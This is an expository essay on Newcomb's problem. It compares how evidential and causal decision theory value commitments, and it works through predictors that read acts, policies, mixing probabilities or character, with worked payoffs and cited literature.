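# Predictors that read an agent's policy, and when precommitment pays for causal and evidential agents

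## Newcomb's problem, two ways to value an act, and what a commitment is worth

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The agent faces two boxes. A near-perfect predictor, often called Omega, has already filled them based on its forecast of what the agent will do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

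In the original story the predictor forecasts one act, but it could instead respond to the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation it might meet. An agent that expects such a predictor may have reason to commit itself beforehand, or to get out of a commitment it has already made. How strong that reason is depends on the predictor and on how the agent values its options. A causal agent values an act by what the act brings about, and an evidential agent values it by what it indicates. In the best-known case the causal agent pays to commit itself and the evidential agent does not. With other predictors, only the evidential agent pays, or both agents want to commit themselves.

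### The two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice, then puts the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or leaves the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor is almost always right, and the agent knows all of this.

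| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, and in each column of the table two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an imaginary friend who knows what is in the opaque box and has agreed to signal the better choice. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow the advice without waiting for the signal.

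The objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Defenders of two-boxing reply that one-boxers get more because they were offered better options, $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and that they chose the worse of the two. Schwarz compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers but did not get rich by flying business. The dispute remains largely unsettled. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

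### Good news and good effects

Each answer comes from a general rule for valuing acts. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Everitt and colleagues build both rules from an act a, an outcome e with utility u(e), and a state s hidden from the agent. In Newcomb's problem, s is whether the opaque box is full or empty.

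EDT: V(a) = Σₑ P(e | a) · u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: V(a) = Σₑ P(e | do(a)) · u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

EDT and CDT differ only in the last factor. EDT uses P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, while CDT uses P(s). The notation do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, stands for an intervention. In a diagram with an arrow from the hidden state to the act, and arrows from both to the outcome, intervening means deleting the arrow into the act and setting the act directly. The act then carries no information about the state, so the probability of a full box doesn't change.

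Now let the predictor err 1% of the time, and let the agent start with even odds that the box is full. By Bayes' rule the probability of a full box given one-boxing is (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99. Given two-boxing it is 0.01. If utility is simply dollars, the values are these:

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000 |

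In one passage, Everitt and colleagues mistakenly give the last figure as 500,500, which is the second product alone. Their tables have the correct sum, 501,000.

Neither verdict depends on such an accurate predictor. The evidential agent takes one box as long as the error rate is below 49.95%, so a predictor slightly better than chance is enough. The causal agent takes both boxes at any error rate, whatever probability p it initially assigns to the opaque box being full, because one-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more.

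The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares several other formulations of CDT. David Lewis's version, for instance, averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its actions. In Newcomb's problem, those hypotheses reduce to "the box is full" and "the box is empty", and the recommendation is the same.

### Binding, penalties and resolve

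An act is what the agent does in the situation that actually arises. A policy specifies an act, or a probability for each act, for every situation the agent might observe. In the original problem the distinction makes no difference, because the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses and its policy covers only one situation. If both boxes were transparent, the policy would cover two situations, seeing the million and seeing an empty box.

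A precommitment is an earlier step that fixes a later act, or changes its payoffs so that the agent will perform it. Agents want such a step when they foresee that they won't carry out the plan they now prefer. Decision theorists call an agent time-consistent if it still prefers the planned act when the time comes to perform it. A causal agent that learns of Newcomb's problem before the predictor makes its forecast would like to be a one-boxer, but it can foresee that once it faces the boxes, it will want to take both for the extra thousand. It might try three things.

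An agent might bind itself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, use "binding" to mean an irrevocable commitment that leaves the agent no later decision to make. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes the later self as an automaton that executes the plan. He considers it uncontroversial that an agent able to bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, and adds that such an agent would one-box without ever deciding to. A defender of two-boxing can therefore endorse the binding and still hold that nobody can rationally choose one box.

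The agent might instead sign a contract that penalizes two-boxing. Everitt and colleagues imagine one with a $2,000 penalty and a $300,000 signing fee. Apart from the fee, the contract leaves one-boxing at $1,000,000 or $0 and lowers two-boxing to $999,000 or a loss of $1,000. One-boxing is now better by $1,000 whichever prediction was made, and any penalty above $1,000 would also make it the better choice. The later self still decides by CDT, but the payoffs have changed.

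The remaining possibility is resolute choice, in which the agent keeps to its plan even though nothing binds it and it faces no penalty for deviating. Edward McClennen, in *Connections* (2012), a chapter of his *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, presents it as a solution for agents whose way of evaluating options is incompatible with standard expected utility theory. EDT and CDT agents are not of that kind, since both maximise expected utility and differ only in which probabilities they use. A causal agent in front of the boxes that left the $1,000 out of resolve would be acting against its own formula.

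Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes this objection in general form. He distinguishes two things people may mean by an ability to bind oneself. One is having extra acts available, each leading directly to the outcome that a given plan would have produced. The other is having extra willpower, so that the agent always does what it planned. He argues that willpower changes nothing for an agent that follows a decision theory throughout. If the plan agrees with the theory, the agent would have carried it out anyway, and if the plan conflicts with the theory, an agent that carries it out has stopped following the theory.

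Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case in which a binding commitment helps but a plan does not. Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one after another. She may eat any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many she loses Eden. Taking each piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so if her choices do not influence one another, she takes them all. If she can bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she keeps Eden and gets most of the apple. Merely announcing that she will stop there is not enough, because after the millionth piece the next one will still be worth taking. The case involves no predictor, and Eve's values never change, whereas Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his.

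### The value of a commitment

Some agents would pay for a binding and some would not take one as a gift. To compare them it helps to have a number. Call the policy an agent would follow if it made no precommitment its unaided policy. The value of a commitment is then

value of the best policy the agent could bind itself to − value of its unaided policy,

with both terms judged at the time when the agent could bind itself, by its own decision theory and its own beliefs. For a causal agent the first term includes whatever the binding itself brings about, such as a change in the forecast. The difference is the most the agent should pay for the binding.

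When the agent would follow the best available policy anyway, the two terms describe the same conduct and their difference is zero, assuming the predictor responds to what the agent will do and does not reward the act of binding. The standard example is the evidential agent in Newcomb's problem. It calculates that one-boxing is the best policy, worth 990,000, and will one-box whether or not it is bound, so a binding commitment could only cost it money.

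Meacham, following Brian Skyrms, uses a related notion for decision rules. A rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers would actually carry out are among those it ranks highest. An agent with a self-recommending rule has nothing to gain from a commitment. Meacham also points out that some failures of self-recommendation don't count against the rule. An agent may know that it will forget how a coin landed before it can bet on the outcome. It may expect its values to change, or, like an alcoholic deciding whether to visit a bar, doubt that it will do what the rule requires. Such agents have ordinary reasons to commit themselves in advance. Isolating the predictor's effect requires setting these cases aside, as Meacham does by considering agents that update their beliefs properly, keep their values and expect to follow their theory.

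Even then, EDT and CDT can rank whole policies differently, before the agent has done anything. Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to sequences of choices and evaluate an agent that refuses the contract and later one-boxes. Judged from the start, that policy is worth 990,000 under EDT and 500,000 under CDT. Refusing and later two-boxing is worth 11,000 under EDT and 501,000 under CDT. Judging from the start changes neither theory's preference, because the later act still counts as evidence under EDT and as an intervention under CDT. Everitt and colleagues also prove that in their model a causal agent gets the same probabilities for what happens next whether it intervenes on its next act alone or on its entire future policy. Thinking in terms of policies therefore doesn't help a causal agent, which has to do something that affects the forecast.

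The causal figures also depend on the starting odds. The figure of 501,000 is correct only if a full box is as likely as an empty one. A causal agent that knows it is a two-boxer, and trusts the predictor, should put the chance of a full box nearer 1%, which makes two-boxing worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. The agent would still choose both boxes, but it would gain much more by binding itself before the prediction, and should be willing to pay much more to do so.

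Arntzenius and colleagues think that a commitment's positive value to an agent does not count against the agent's decision theory. On their view, an agent that does badly only because it cannot bind itself is unlucky in its abilities, but its reasoning is sound. Meacham argues that this excuse should be rejected, and he observes that, if accepted, it would favour EDT. Evidential agents end up poor in some cases, but in the cases Meacham examines, they could avoid this by binding themselves early enough. A causal agent cannot do the same if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because nothing the agent does can affect the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT describes a milder position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but still irrational to one-box.

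Cultivating a disposition can also leave an agent worse off if the agent does not know which predictor it will meet. Schwarz's example is a demon who works out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem and fills the opaque box only for two-boxers. Everyone who faces this demon takes both boxes, but those committed to one-boxing in the original problem leave with $1,000, while those committed to two-boxing leave with $1,001,000. If both predictors are infallible, the one-boxing commitment gains $999,000 with Newcomb's predictor and loses $1,000,000 with Schwarz's demon, so it is worth making only if the agent is at least slightly more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor. A reader of Schwarz's post objected that many people reward those they judge trustworthy, and that vengeful demons are rare. That may well be true, but it is a claim about which predictors exist, and it does not follow from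 any decision theory.

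## What the predictor reads, and what the agent's act then reveals

Newcomb's problem is usually told without explaining how the predictor forecasts the agent's choice. The predictor might foresee the act itself, or it might know how likely the agent is to perform each act, what the agent would do in situations that never arise, or only what sort of agent it faces. These predictors could all have the same record of success and still give an agent different reasons to act, because how much an act reveals about the forecast depends on what the predictor read.

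### Four bases for a forecast

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin, taking one box on heads and both on tails. A predictor that foresees acts also foresees how the coin will land, so the agent gets $1,000,000 after heads and $1,000 after tails. Suppose instead that the predictor reads only the agent's mixing probabilities, the chance the agent gives to each act. It knows that the coin is fair but not how it will land, so it makes its own random draw, with a half chance of predicting one-boxing. The agent could then receive any of the four payoffs, including nothing.

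The agent wins $500,500 on average with either predictor. If the predictor foresaw the act, heads means that the opaque box is full. If it read only the probabilities, the box is full half the time whichever way the coin lands.

If both boxes are transparent, the agent's policy covers two situations, seeing the predictor's box full and seeing it empty. With two acts available in each, there are four deterministic policies. A predictor that reads the full policy can fill the box or leave it empty because of what the agent would do in a situation the agent never faces, and the agent's act then reveals only part of the policy.

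Finally, the predictor might examine something from which the policy follows, such as the agent's character, brain or source code. A predictor that has a deterministic agent's complete program can in principle work out the whole policy, for instance by simulating the agent. If it knows only a rougher trait, or how the agent acted in some other problem, it can judge only what the agent tends to do.

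| What the predictor reads | Example | What the agent must know about itself before its act reveals nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Omega foresees how the agent's coin will land | The act itself |
| Mixing probabilities | Omega knows that the coin is fair | The probabilities |
| The full policy | Omega knows what the agent would do on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one | The policy |
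| A trait or program | Omega judges the agent's character or inspects its code | The trait or the program |

In the original problem, an agent that never randomises has only two policies, and each leads to exactly one act, so you can infer the act from the policy and the policy from the act. The distinction between policy and act starts to matter when the agent randomises, sometimes fails to follow its policy, or sees something before it chooses.

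### The dependence function

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give a general way to describe a predictor that responds to mixing probabilities. They call the parts of the world that vary with the agent's policy its "dependants". A dependant may be a predictor's forecast or another person who reasons much as the agent does. If A is the set of available acts and Δ(A) the set of probability distributions over them, the dependence function for n dependants is

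F : Δ(A) → Δ(A)ⁿ

A function takes the agent's policy as input and returns a policy for each dependant. It represents what the agent believes about the connection between them, which need not be causal. Once these policies are fixed, each act is a separate random draw from the relevant policy. In the basic version, the agent's policy is the same in every state, so the agent can randomise but cannot respond differently to different observations.

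For Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes one box and F(p) the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. The agent's expected winnings are

1,000,000 × F(p) + 1,000 × (1 − p).

If a predictor reads probabilities perfectly, F(p) = p. Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is 75% accurate, which fills the box with probability 0.75 for an agent certain to one-box and 0.25 for an agent certain to two-box. If F is a straight line between those points, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. One-boxing for certain is then worth $750,000, two-boxing for certain is worth $251,000, and every mixture is worth an amount in between.

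When F is a straight line, so are the expected winnings, and no mixture can beat both pure policies. A curved function can make a mixture best, as in an example from the same paper. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and faces the decision twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea receives 3 if both cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 0 if she alone cooperates and 2 if both defect. If she cooperates with probability p, and Theodora cooperates each time with probability F(p), Dorothea's expected payoff is 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p).

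In one version, Theodora resembles Dorothea but is less decisive, and F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would produce this curve if she sampled three of Dorothea's possible acts and followed the majority five times in six. Dorothea gets about 2.08 if she always cooperates or always defects, but about 2.19 if she cooperates with a probability of about 0.88. In the other version, F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1), so Dorothea's payoff is 2.3 + 0.4p and she should cooperate with certainty.

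Cooper and colleagues' methods require F to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the agent's probabilities never makes the forecast jump. A predictor with a cut-off breaks this condition, such as one that fills the box for anyone whose chance of one-boxing is at least half. With that predictor, an agent that tosses a fair coin always finds the box full and averages $1,000,500, which is $500 more than a reliable one-boxer gets. A different predictor could leave the box empty for anyone who randomises at all, and tossing the coin would then be a costly mistake. "Near-perfect" describes a predictor's success only with agents that don't randomise, so an agent can't tell from that description which of these predictors it faces.

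### How steeply the forecast has to respond

The straight-line predictor also appears in work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, contrast environments that respond to an agent's acts with environments that respond to its policy. One of their examples is a self-driving car among human drivers who have come to expect its driving style. Their version of Newcomb's predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and has an accuracy a between 0.5 and 1. It forecasts one-boxing with probability

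p(2a − 1) + (1 − a).

The formula equals pa + (1 − p)(1 − a), which is the probability that results if the predictor draws a forecast from the agent's own probabilities and then reverses it with probability 1 − a. At a = 1 the forecast probability is p, and at a = 0.5 the forecast is a coin toss independent of the agent.

Putting the formula into the expected winnings gives

1,000,000 × [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + 1,000 × (1 − p).

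Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore changes the total by 1,000,000 × (2a − 1) − 1,000. This is positive when 2a − 1 is greater than 0.001, so one-boxing is the best policy whenever a exceeds 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005, every mixture is worth the same. The evidential agent has the same threshold in the original problem, where it one-boxes if the predictor's error rate is below 49.95%.

Aryal and colleagues used boxes worth $1 and $10, which move the threshold to 0.55. They tested an "infra-Bayesian" agent, which judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across the hypotheses the agent takes seriously. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent took both boxes below 0.55 and one box above it. The experiment confirms that the agent finds the best policy when it knows how the forecast depends on p. It didn't test whether an agent could learn this from experience, because the agent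 was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, arrives at a more general condition that covers curved responses as well. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, t the agent's probability of two-boxing, and q(t) the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The agent expects xt + z(1 − q(t)), which changes with t at the rate

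x − z × q′(t),

where q′(t) is the slope of the forecast, the rate at which a forecast of two-boxing becomes more likely as t rises. If the slope is below x/z for every t, the agent should take both boxes. If it is above x/z for every t, the agent should take one. With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001. One more percentage point of two-boxing earns the agent $10 on average, and it costs $10,000 multiplied by the slope. For the predictor of Aryal and colleagues the slope is 2a − 1 everywhere, so the two papers give the same threshold.

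When the slope is below x/z for some values of t and above it for others, Sjölander sets q′(t) = x/z and takes the solution as the best policy. This is correct only if the slope increases with t. For example, a predictor with q(t) = t² barely reacts to a small chance of two-boxing, so the best policy is to two-box with probability 0.0005, which gains an average of 25 cents over always one-boxing. If the forecast instead responds sharply at first and then levels off, the same equation can give the worst policy available.

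A predictor's accuracy doesn't determine its slope. Suppose 99% of a crowd take both boxes. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 99% of the time, but its slope is zero, and nobody could fill the box by changing policy. Another predictor might examine each person and be right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. It would be less accurate with this crowd, but its slope would be 0.8, and everyone who faced it would do far better as a one-boxer.

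Sjölander applies the same ratio to predictors that read traits. He imagines a policy-maker who can make everyone follow either CDT or EDT, and writes Δ for how much more often the predictor would forecast two-boxing under CDT than under EDT. Causal agents do better if Δ is less than x/z. The reform would not change the forecasts of a predictor that relies on age, sex and education, so Δ would be zero. It might well change the forecasts of one that watches eye movements, body language or neural activity. An individual evidential agent instead compares x/z with how strongly acts and forecasts are correlated in the population. Age and education can produce a strong correlation even if Δ is zero, and an evidential agent that relied on the population figures would then one-box without benefit.

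### Screening off

One fact screens off another when, once the first is known, the second adds no information. The forecasts of a predictor that reads mixing probabilities are a clear case. Let the agent know that it will one-box with probability 0.5. The box is then full with probability 0.5, and the draw that settles the agent's act is independent of the draw that settled the forecast. In symbols,

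P(full | policy, act) = P(full | policy).

An evidential agent with this knowledge values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, the same values a causal agent assigns when it starts with even odds. It therefore prefers to take both boxes, even though it would rank one-boxing with certainty as the best policy.

A program that learns the average reward of each act by trial and error can make the same mistake. While it one-boxes half the time, the box is full equally often whichever act it tries, and two-boxing averages $1,000 more. The program shifts towards two-boxing, and the predictor fills the box less and less often. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse proved a general result about such learners in 2021. Aryal and colleagues summarise it as showing that these learners can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, and may never settle on the best one.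 A policy is ratifiable if an agent that assumes it follows the policy sees no better act.

Screening off requires that an agent whose policy is known could still take either act, because it randomises or makes mistakes. If the agent is certain it will one-box, it gives two-boxing a probability of zero, and the probability of a full box given two-boxing is undefined.

### A predictor that judges character

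Suppose every agent is either a one-boxer or a two-boxer by type, and a predictor can identify an agent's type without error but can't foresee when the agent will act out of type. It fills the box for one-boxers and leaves it empty for two-boxers. Agents of both types act out of type 1% of the time, so the predictor is right 99% of the time, like the one in the standard example, but it is wrong only about agents who act out of type.

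What an act reveals now depends on how sure the agent already is of its type. If r is the probability the agent gives to being a one-boxer, Bayes' rule yields

P(full | one box) = 0.99r / (0.99r + 0.01(1 − r))

P(full | both boxes) = 0.01r / (0.01r + 0.99(1 − r))

| Agent's probability of being a one-boxer | One box, under EDT | Both boxes, under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
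| 1 in 100 | $500,000 | $1,102 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $9,804 | $1,001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $989 | $1,000 |

If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer, the values are those of the standard problem. An agent that gives itself only a 1% chance of being a one-boxer still takes one box. It thinks it is 99 times as likely to be a two-boxer as a one-boxer, but a one-boxer is 99 times as likely as a two-boxer to take one box. These factors cancel, so if the agent saw itself take one box, it would put the chance of a million at one half.

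EDT instead recommends taking both boxes when the agent puts its chance of being a one-boxer at 1 in 100,000. Among ten million agents for whom this estimate is accurate, 100 are one-boxers, and 99 of those take one box. About 100,000 two-boxers also take one box by mistake, so fewer than one in a thousand of the agents who take one box find the million. Taking one box therefore raises the agent's expected payoff from the opaque box by about $989 but gives up the $1,000 in the other. If the agent puts its chance of being a one-boxer below roughly 1 in 98,900, it takes both boxes under EDT, as it would under CDT.

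Before the predictor reads its type, this evidential agent expects about $1,000 without a commitment. If it can bind itself to one-boxing, and the predictor counts a bound agent as a one-boxer, it will get $1,000,000, so the commitment is worth about $999,000 to it. In the standard problem, a commitment is worth nothing to an evidential agent because the agent would one-box anyway. Here the agent still ranks the one-boxing policy highest, but by the time it chooses, one-boxing would be too weak a sign of that policy to justify giving up $1,000.

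The example needs lapses that the predictor can't foresee, and an unlikely act can still be predictable. A smoke alarm rarely sounds, but anyone who sees that the kitchen is on fire can predict that it will. If the causes of a lapse are already present when the predictor examines the agent, a sufficiently thorough predictor will detect them and predict the lapse. It is then predicting the agent's act as well as judging its character, so an evidential agent should take one box however sure it is of its type. With a predictor that judges character, EDT can recommend two-boxing only if the lapses are caused by something that happens after the examination or something the predictor doesn't examine.

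### Can a deliberating agent be so sure of its type?

A defender of one-boxing can object to the figure of 1 in 100,000. An agent still deliberating does not yet know its type, which may depend partly on how the deliberation goes. If it begins near even odds, EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000. Noticing this gives the agent a reason to think it is a one-boxer, which moves it further from the extreme confidence that would make two-boxing attractive.

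David Lewis thought that some agents cannot know themselves before they act. Daniel Dohrn's paper *Egan and Agents* quotes Lewis's remark that for "the dithery and the self-deceptive" imagining a decision teaches less than making it. Lewis, a causal decision theorist, used this point as an objection to EDT, because EDT does recommend one-boxing if the agent learns something new by acting.

The objection is persuasive against anyone who claims to be a two-boxer after a moment's introspection, since even 99.9% confidence would leave one-boxing with a much higher expected value. It is less persuasive against an agent that has thought about the problem for years, has always concluded that it should take both boxes, and can point to its record in similar choices. Such an agent's belief also supports itself, because an evidential agent that is sure enough of being a two-boxer finds two-boxing better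 and has no reason to change its mind.

Extreme confidence in being a one-boxer has the opposite effect. The formulas are symmetrical, so if an agent puts its chance of being a one-boxer at 99,999 in 100,000, taking both boxes would lower its expected payoff from the opaque box by only about $989 and add $1,000 from the other box. Its confidence that it will one-box therefore gives it a reason to take both. If the agent notices this and lowers its confidence, one-boxing becomes attractive again. Dohrn describes the same wavering in agents that learn about themselves from their own inclinations and can revise their choice in response.

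### The tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists welcome screening off because they want EDT to agree with CDT in problems of this kind. They argue that an agent with enough self-knowledge will always find that its act gives it no new evidence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, introduces the argument with an agent that feels a tickle in its left little finger exactly when the box is full. Once the agent has checked its finger, its act gives it no further evidence about the box, so it should take the extra $1,000.

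Real agents have no such finger, but Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has a substitute, the "metatickle", which is its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. The predictor must rely on a common cause of the forecast and the act. Eells held that in a rational agent this cause can influence the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows them therefore already has whatever information its act could give about the forecast. For Richard Jeffrey, the relevant beliefs are those the agent holds at the end of deliberation. At the start the act is evidence about the box, but by the end the agent knows its own mind and the act gives no further evidence.

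Huw Price defended EDT differently, with the example of Coco, who likes chocolate and suffers from migraines. An early stage of migraine causes a craving for chocolate, but chocolate itself is harmless. In *Egan and Agents*, Dohrn assigns the chocolate a value of 1 and a migraine −100. If the probability of the early stage is 90% given that Coco eats and 20% given that he abstains, EDT values eating at −89 and abstaining at −20, so it seems he should abstain. Price replies that Coco would be abstaining only to avoid bad news. Most people who abstain do so because they have no craving, and the 20% describes them. It isn't a reliable guide to people with Coco's motive, so he may as well enjoy the chocolate.

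Dohrn points out that this defence doesn't carry over to Newcomb's original problem. People who take one box can all be expected to do so because it's a sign that the million is there. An agent that one-boxes for that reason is a typical one-boxer, so the predictor's record applies to it.

Brian Skyrms identified a difficulty in Eells and Jeffrey's version by asking how deliberation would get the agent to the end state. In his model, as Huttegger reconstructs it, the agent has a current probability of taking both boxes and raises or lowers it according to which act now looks better under EDT. Following Eells and Jeffrey, Skyrms assumed that the act becomes less informative as the agent becomes surer of what it will do. So the gap between P(full | one box) and P(full | both boxes) shrinks to zero as the probability of two-boxing approaches either 0 or 1.

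With the usual payoffs, one-boxing looks better whenever that gap is above 0.001. For an undecided agent the gap is large, so it leans towards one box. As it becomes nearly certain of one-boxing, the gap falls below 0.001 and two-boxing looks better, which makes it less certain again. It ends just short of certainty, indifferent between the acts. Only an agent that starts almost certain of two-boxing settles on two boxes. The judge of character produces the same pattern if the agent adjusts its belief about its type in this way. An agent that starts at even odds ends with a probability of about 1 in 98,900 that it is a two-boxer, and has no reason to prefer either act. EDT and CDT still disagree, because CDT forbids one-boxing.

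Eells answered that agents also feel some urgency to decide and will not stay in such a state. Huttegger objects that this adds something new to the agent's psychology and so changes the decision theory. He thinks Skyrms was wrong to assume that the act stops being informative only when the agent is nearly certain what it will do. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, as the agent learns about its inclinations, and once they are equal they stay equal. The agent may lean towards one box for a while, but when the gap between the probabilities falls below 0.001 it turns towards two boxes, and from almost any starting point it ends up certain to take both.

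Skyrms had put in doubt whether the tickle defence is consistent with a sensible-looking account of deliberation, and Huttegger's result shows that it is. But Huttegger assumes in the model that the two probabilities converge, which an opponent would deny. The assumption is plausible if the predictor relied on beliefs and desires that the agent can find by introspection. If the predictor also foresees slips, or relies on something introspection doesn't reach, thinking longer need not close the gap between the probabilities. Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT can still conflict when agents expect not to be fully effective in carrying out their decisions. This seems to include an agent that expects to act out of type 1% of the time.

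The defence also undercuts one reason for favouring EDT, which is that its followers need no commitments. Suppose an evidential agent foresees that deliberation will lead it to take both boxes, and that a 99% accurate predictor will probably foresee this too. Before the reading, it values the two-boxing policy at $11,000 and the one-boxing policy at $990,000. It should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind itself to one-boxing, as a causal agent in its position would.

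## Committing before and after the predictor has looked

Few evidential agents are sure enough of what the boxes contain to take both. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent one-boxes anyway, so it has little use for precommitment. The causal agent would pay a lot to commit itself to one-boxing, but only if it could do so before the predictor reads its policy.

### What the contract is worth

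Everitt and colleagues analyze the standard case, which they call "Newcomb with Precommitment". The agent first decides whether to sign a contract that carries a $300,000 fee and a $2,000 fine for two-boxing. If the agent signs, the predictor expects one-boxing and fills the opaque box. If the agent refuses, the problem continues as usual, with a predictor that errs 1% of the time and even odds that the box is full. The agent therefore has four possible policies.

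| Policy | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then one-box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, then two-box | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, then one-box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, then two-box | 11,000 | 501,000 |

CDT and EDT give the same values for agents that sign, because the box is then certainly full and the later act is no evidence about its contents. A signer gets $1,000,000 less the fee if it one-boxes, and $1,001,000 less the fee and the fine if it two-boxes. Agents that refuse face the original problem. The best policy under EDT is to refuse the contract and one-box, while the best policy under CDT is to sign it and one-box.

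The fee of $300,000 is only one point in a wide range over which the two agents disagree. Call the fee c. Signing and one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 − c to either agent. The evidential agent compares this with the 990,000 it expects without a contract, so it signs if the fee is below $10,000. The causal agent compares it with two-boxing, which is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 if p is its probability that the box will be full without the contract. It therefore signs if

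c < 999,000 − 1,000,000p.

At even odds, the causal agent will pay up to $499,000. If it expects the predictor to identify it as a two-boxer, p is 0.01 and it will pay up to $989,000.

A causal agent should pay up to $490,000 more for the contract if it sets p, the probability that the box is full anyway, at 1% rather than 50%. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, sets p at 1% but leaves open whether a causal agent should revise p when it notices what it is about to do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) derives the 1% estimate from the predictor's 99% chance of anticipating that a causal agent will two-box. The 50% estimate suits only an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do. If the fee is $300,000, the causal agent signs under either estimate, because it would refuse only if it thought p was above 69.9%.

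The evidential agent would pay up to $10,000 for the contract because signing guarantees a forecast of one-boxing. Without the contract, the predictor mistakes a one-boxer for a two-boxer one time in a hundred and leaves the box empty, which costs the agent an average of 1% of $1,000,000. If the contract only bound the agent to one-box, and the predictor still read the agent with its usual accuracy, a bound agent would expect $990,000. The evidential agent expects that much without a contract, so it would pay nothing, and the causal agent's top price would fall to $489,000 or $979,000.

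The evidential agent refuses the $300,000 contract because it would one-box anyway, which makes an ordinary binding commitment worthless to it. It still takes the predictor into account. It gives up the $1,000 in the transparent box because its choice is evidence about the forecast, and it would pay a modest sum to make the forecast more reliable.

The fine doesn't benefit either agent once the forecast is settled. If signing guaranteed a full box and carried no fine, both agents would sign, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000 less the fee. Each would therefore pay $1,000 more for this contract than for one with the fine. But the predictor would then be wrong about everyone who signed. The fine gives it good reason to expect signers to take only one box.

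### When the binding comes too late

If the agent can sign only after the predictor has filled the box, the causal agent no longer wants the contract, as Everitt and colleagues observe. If the box is full with probability p, the agent expects $1,000,000p if it binds itself to one-boxing and $1,000 more if it doesn't, so it would want at least $1,000 to sign. The evidential agent expects $990,000 with or without the contract, so it is indifferent to a free contract and would not pay for one.

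| When the agent can bind itself to one-boxing | Most the causal agent would pay | Most the evidential agent would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reading, and the binding settles the forecast | $499,000 to $989,000 | $10,000 |
| Before the reading, and the predictor still errs 1% of the time | $489,000 to $979,000 | $0 |
| After the reading | Nothing; it would want $1,000 to accept | $0 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes a well-known comparison that depends on this timing, between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. The smoking lesion is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. Some people there have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000, so the payoffs match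 those of Newcomb's problem.

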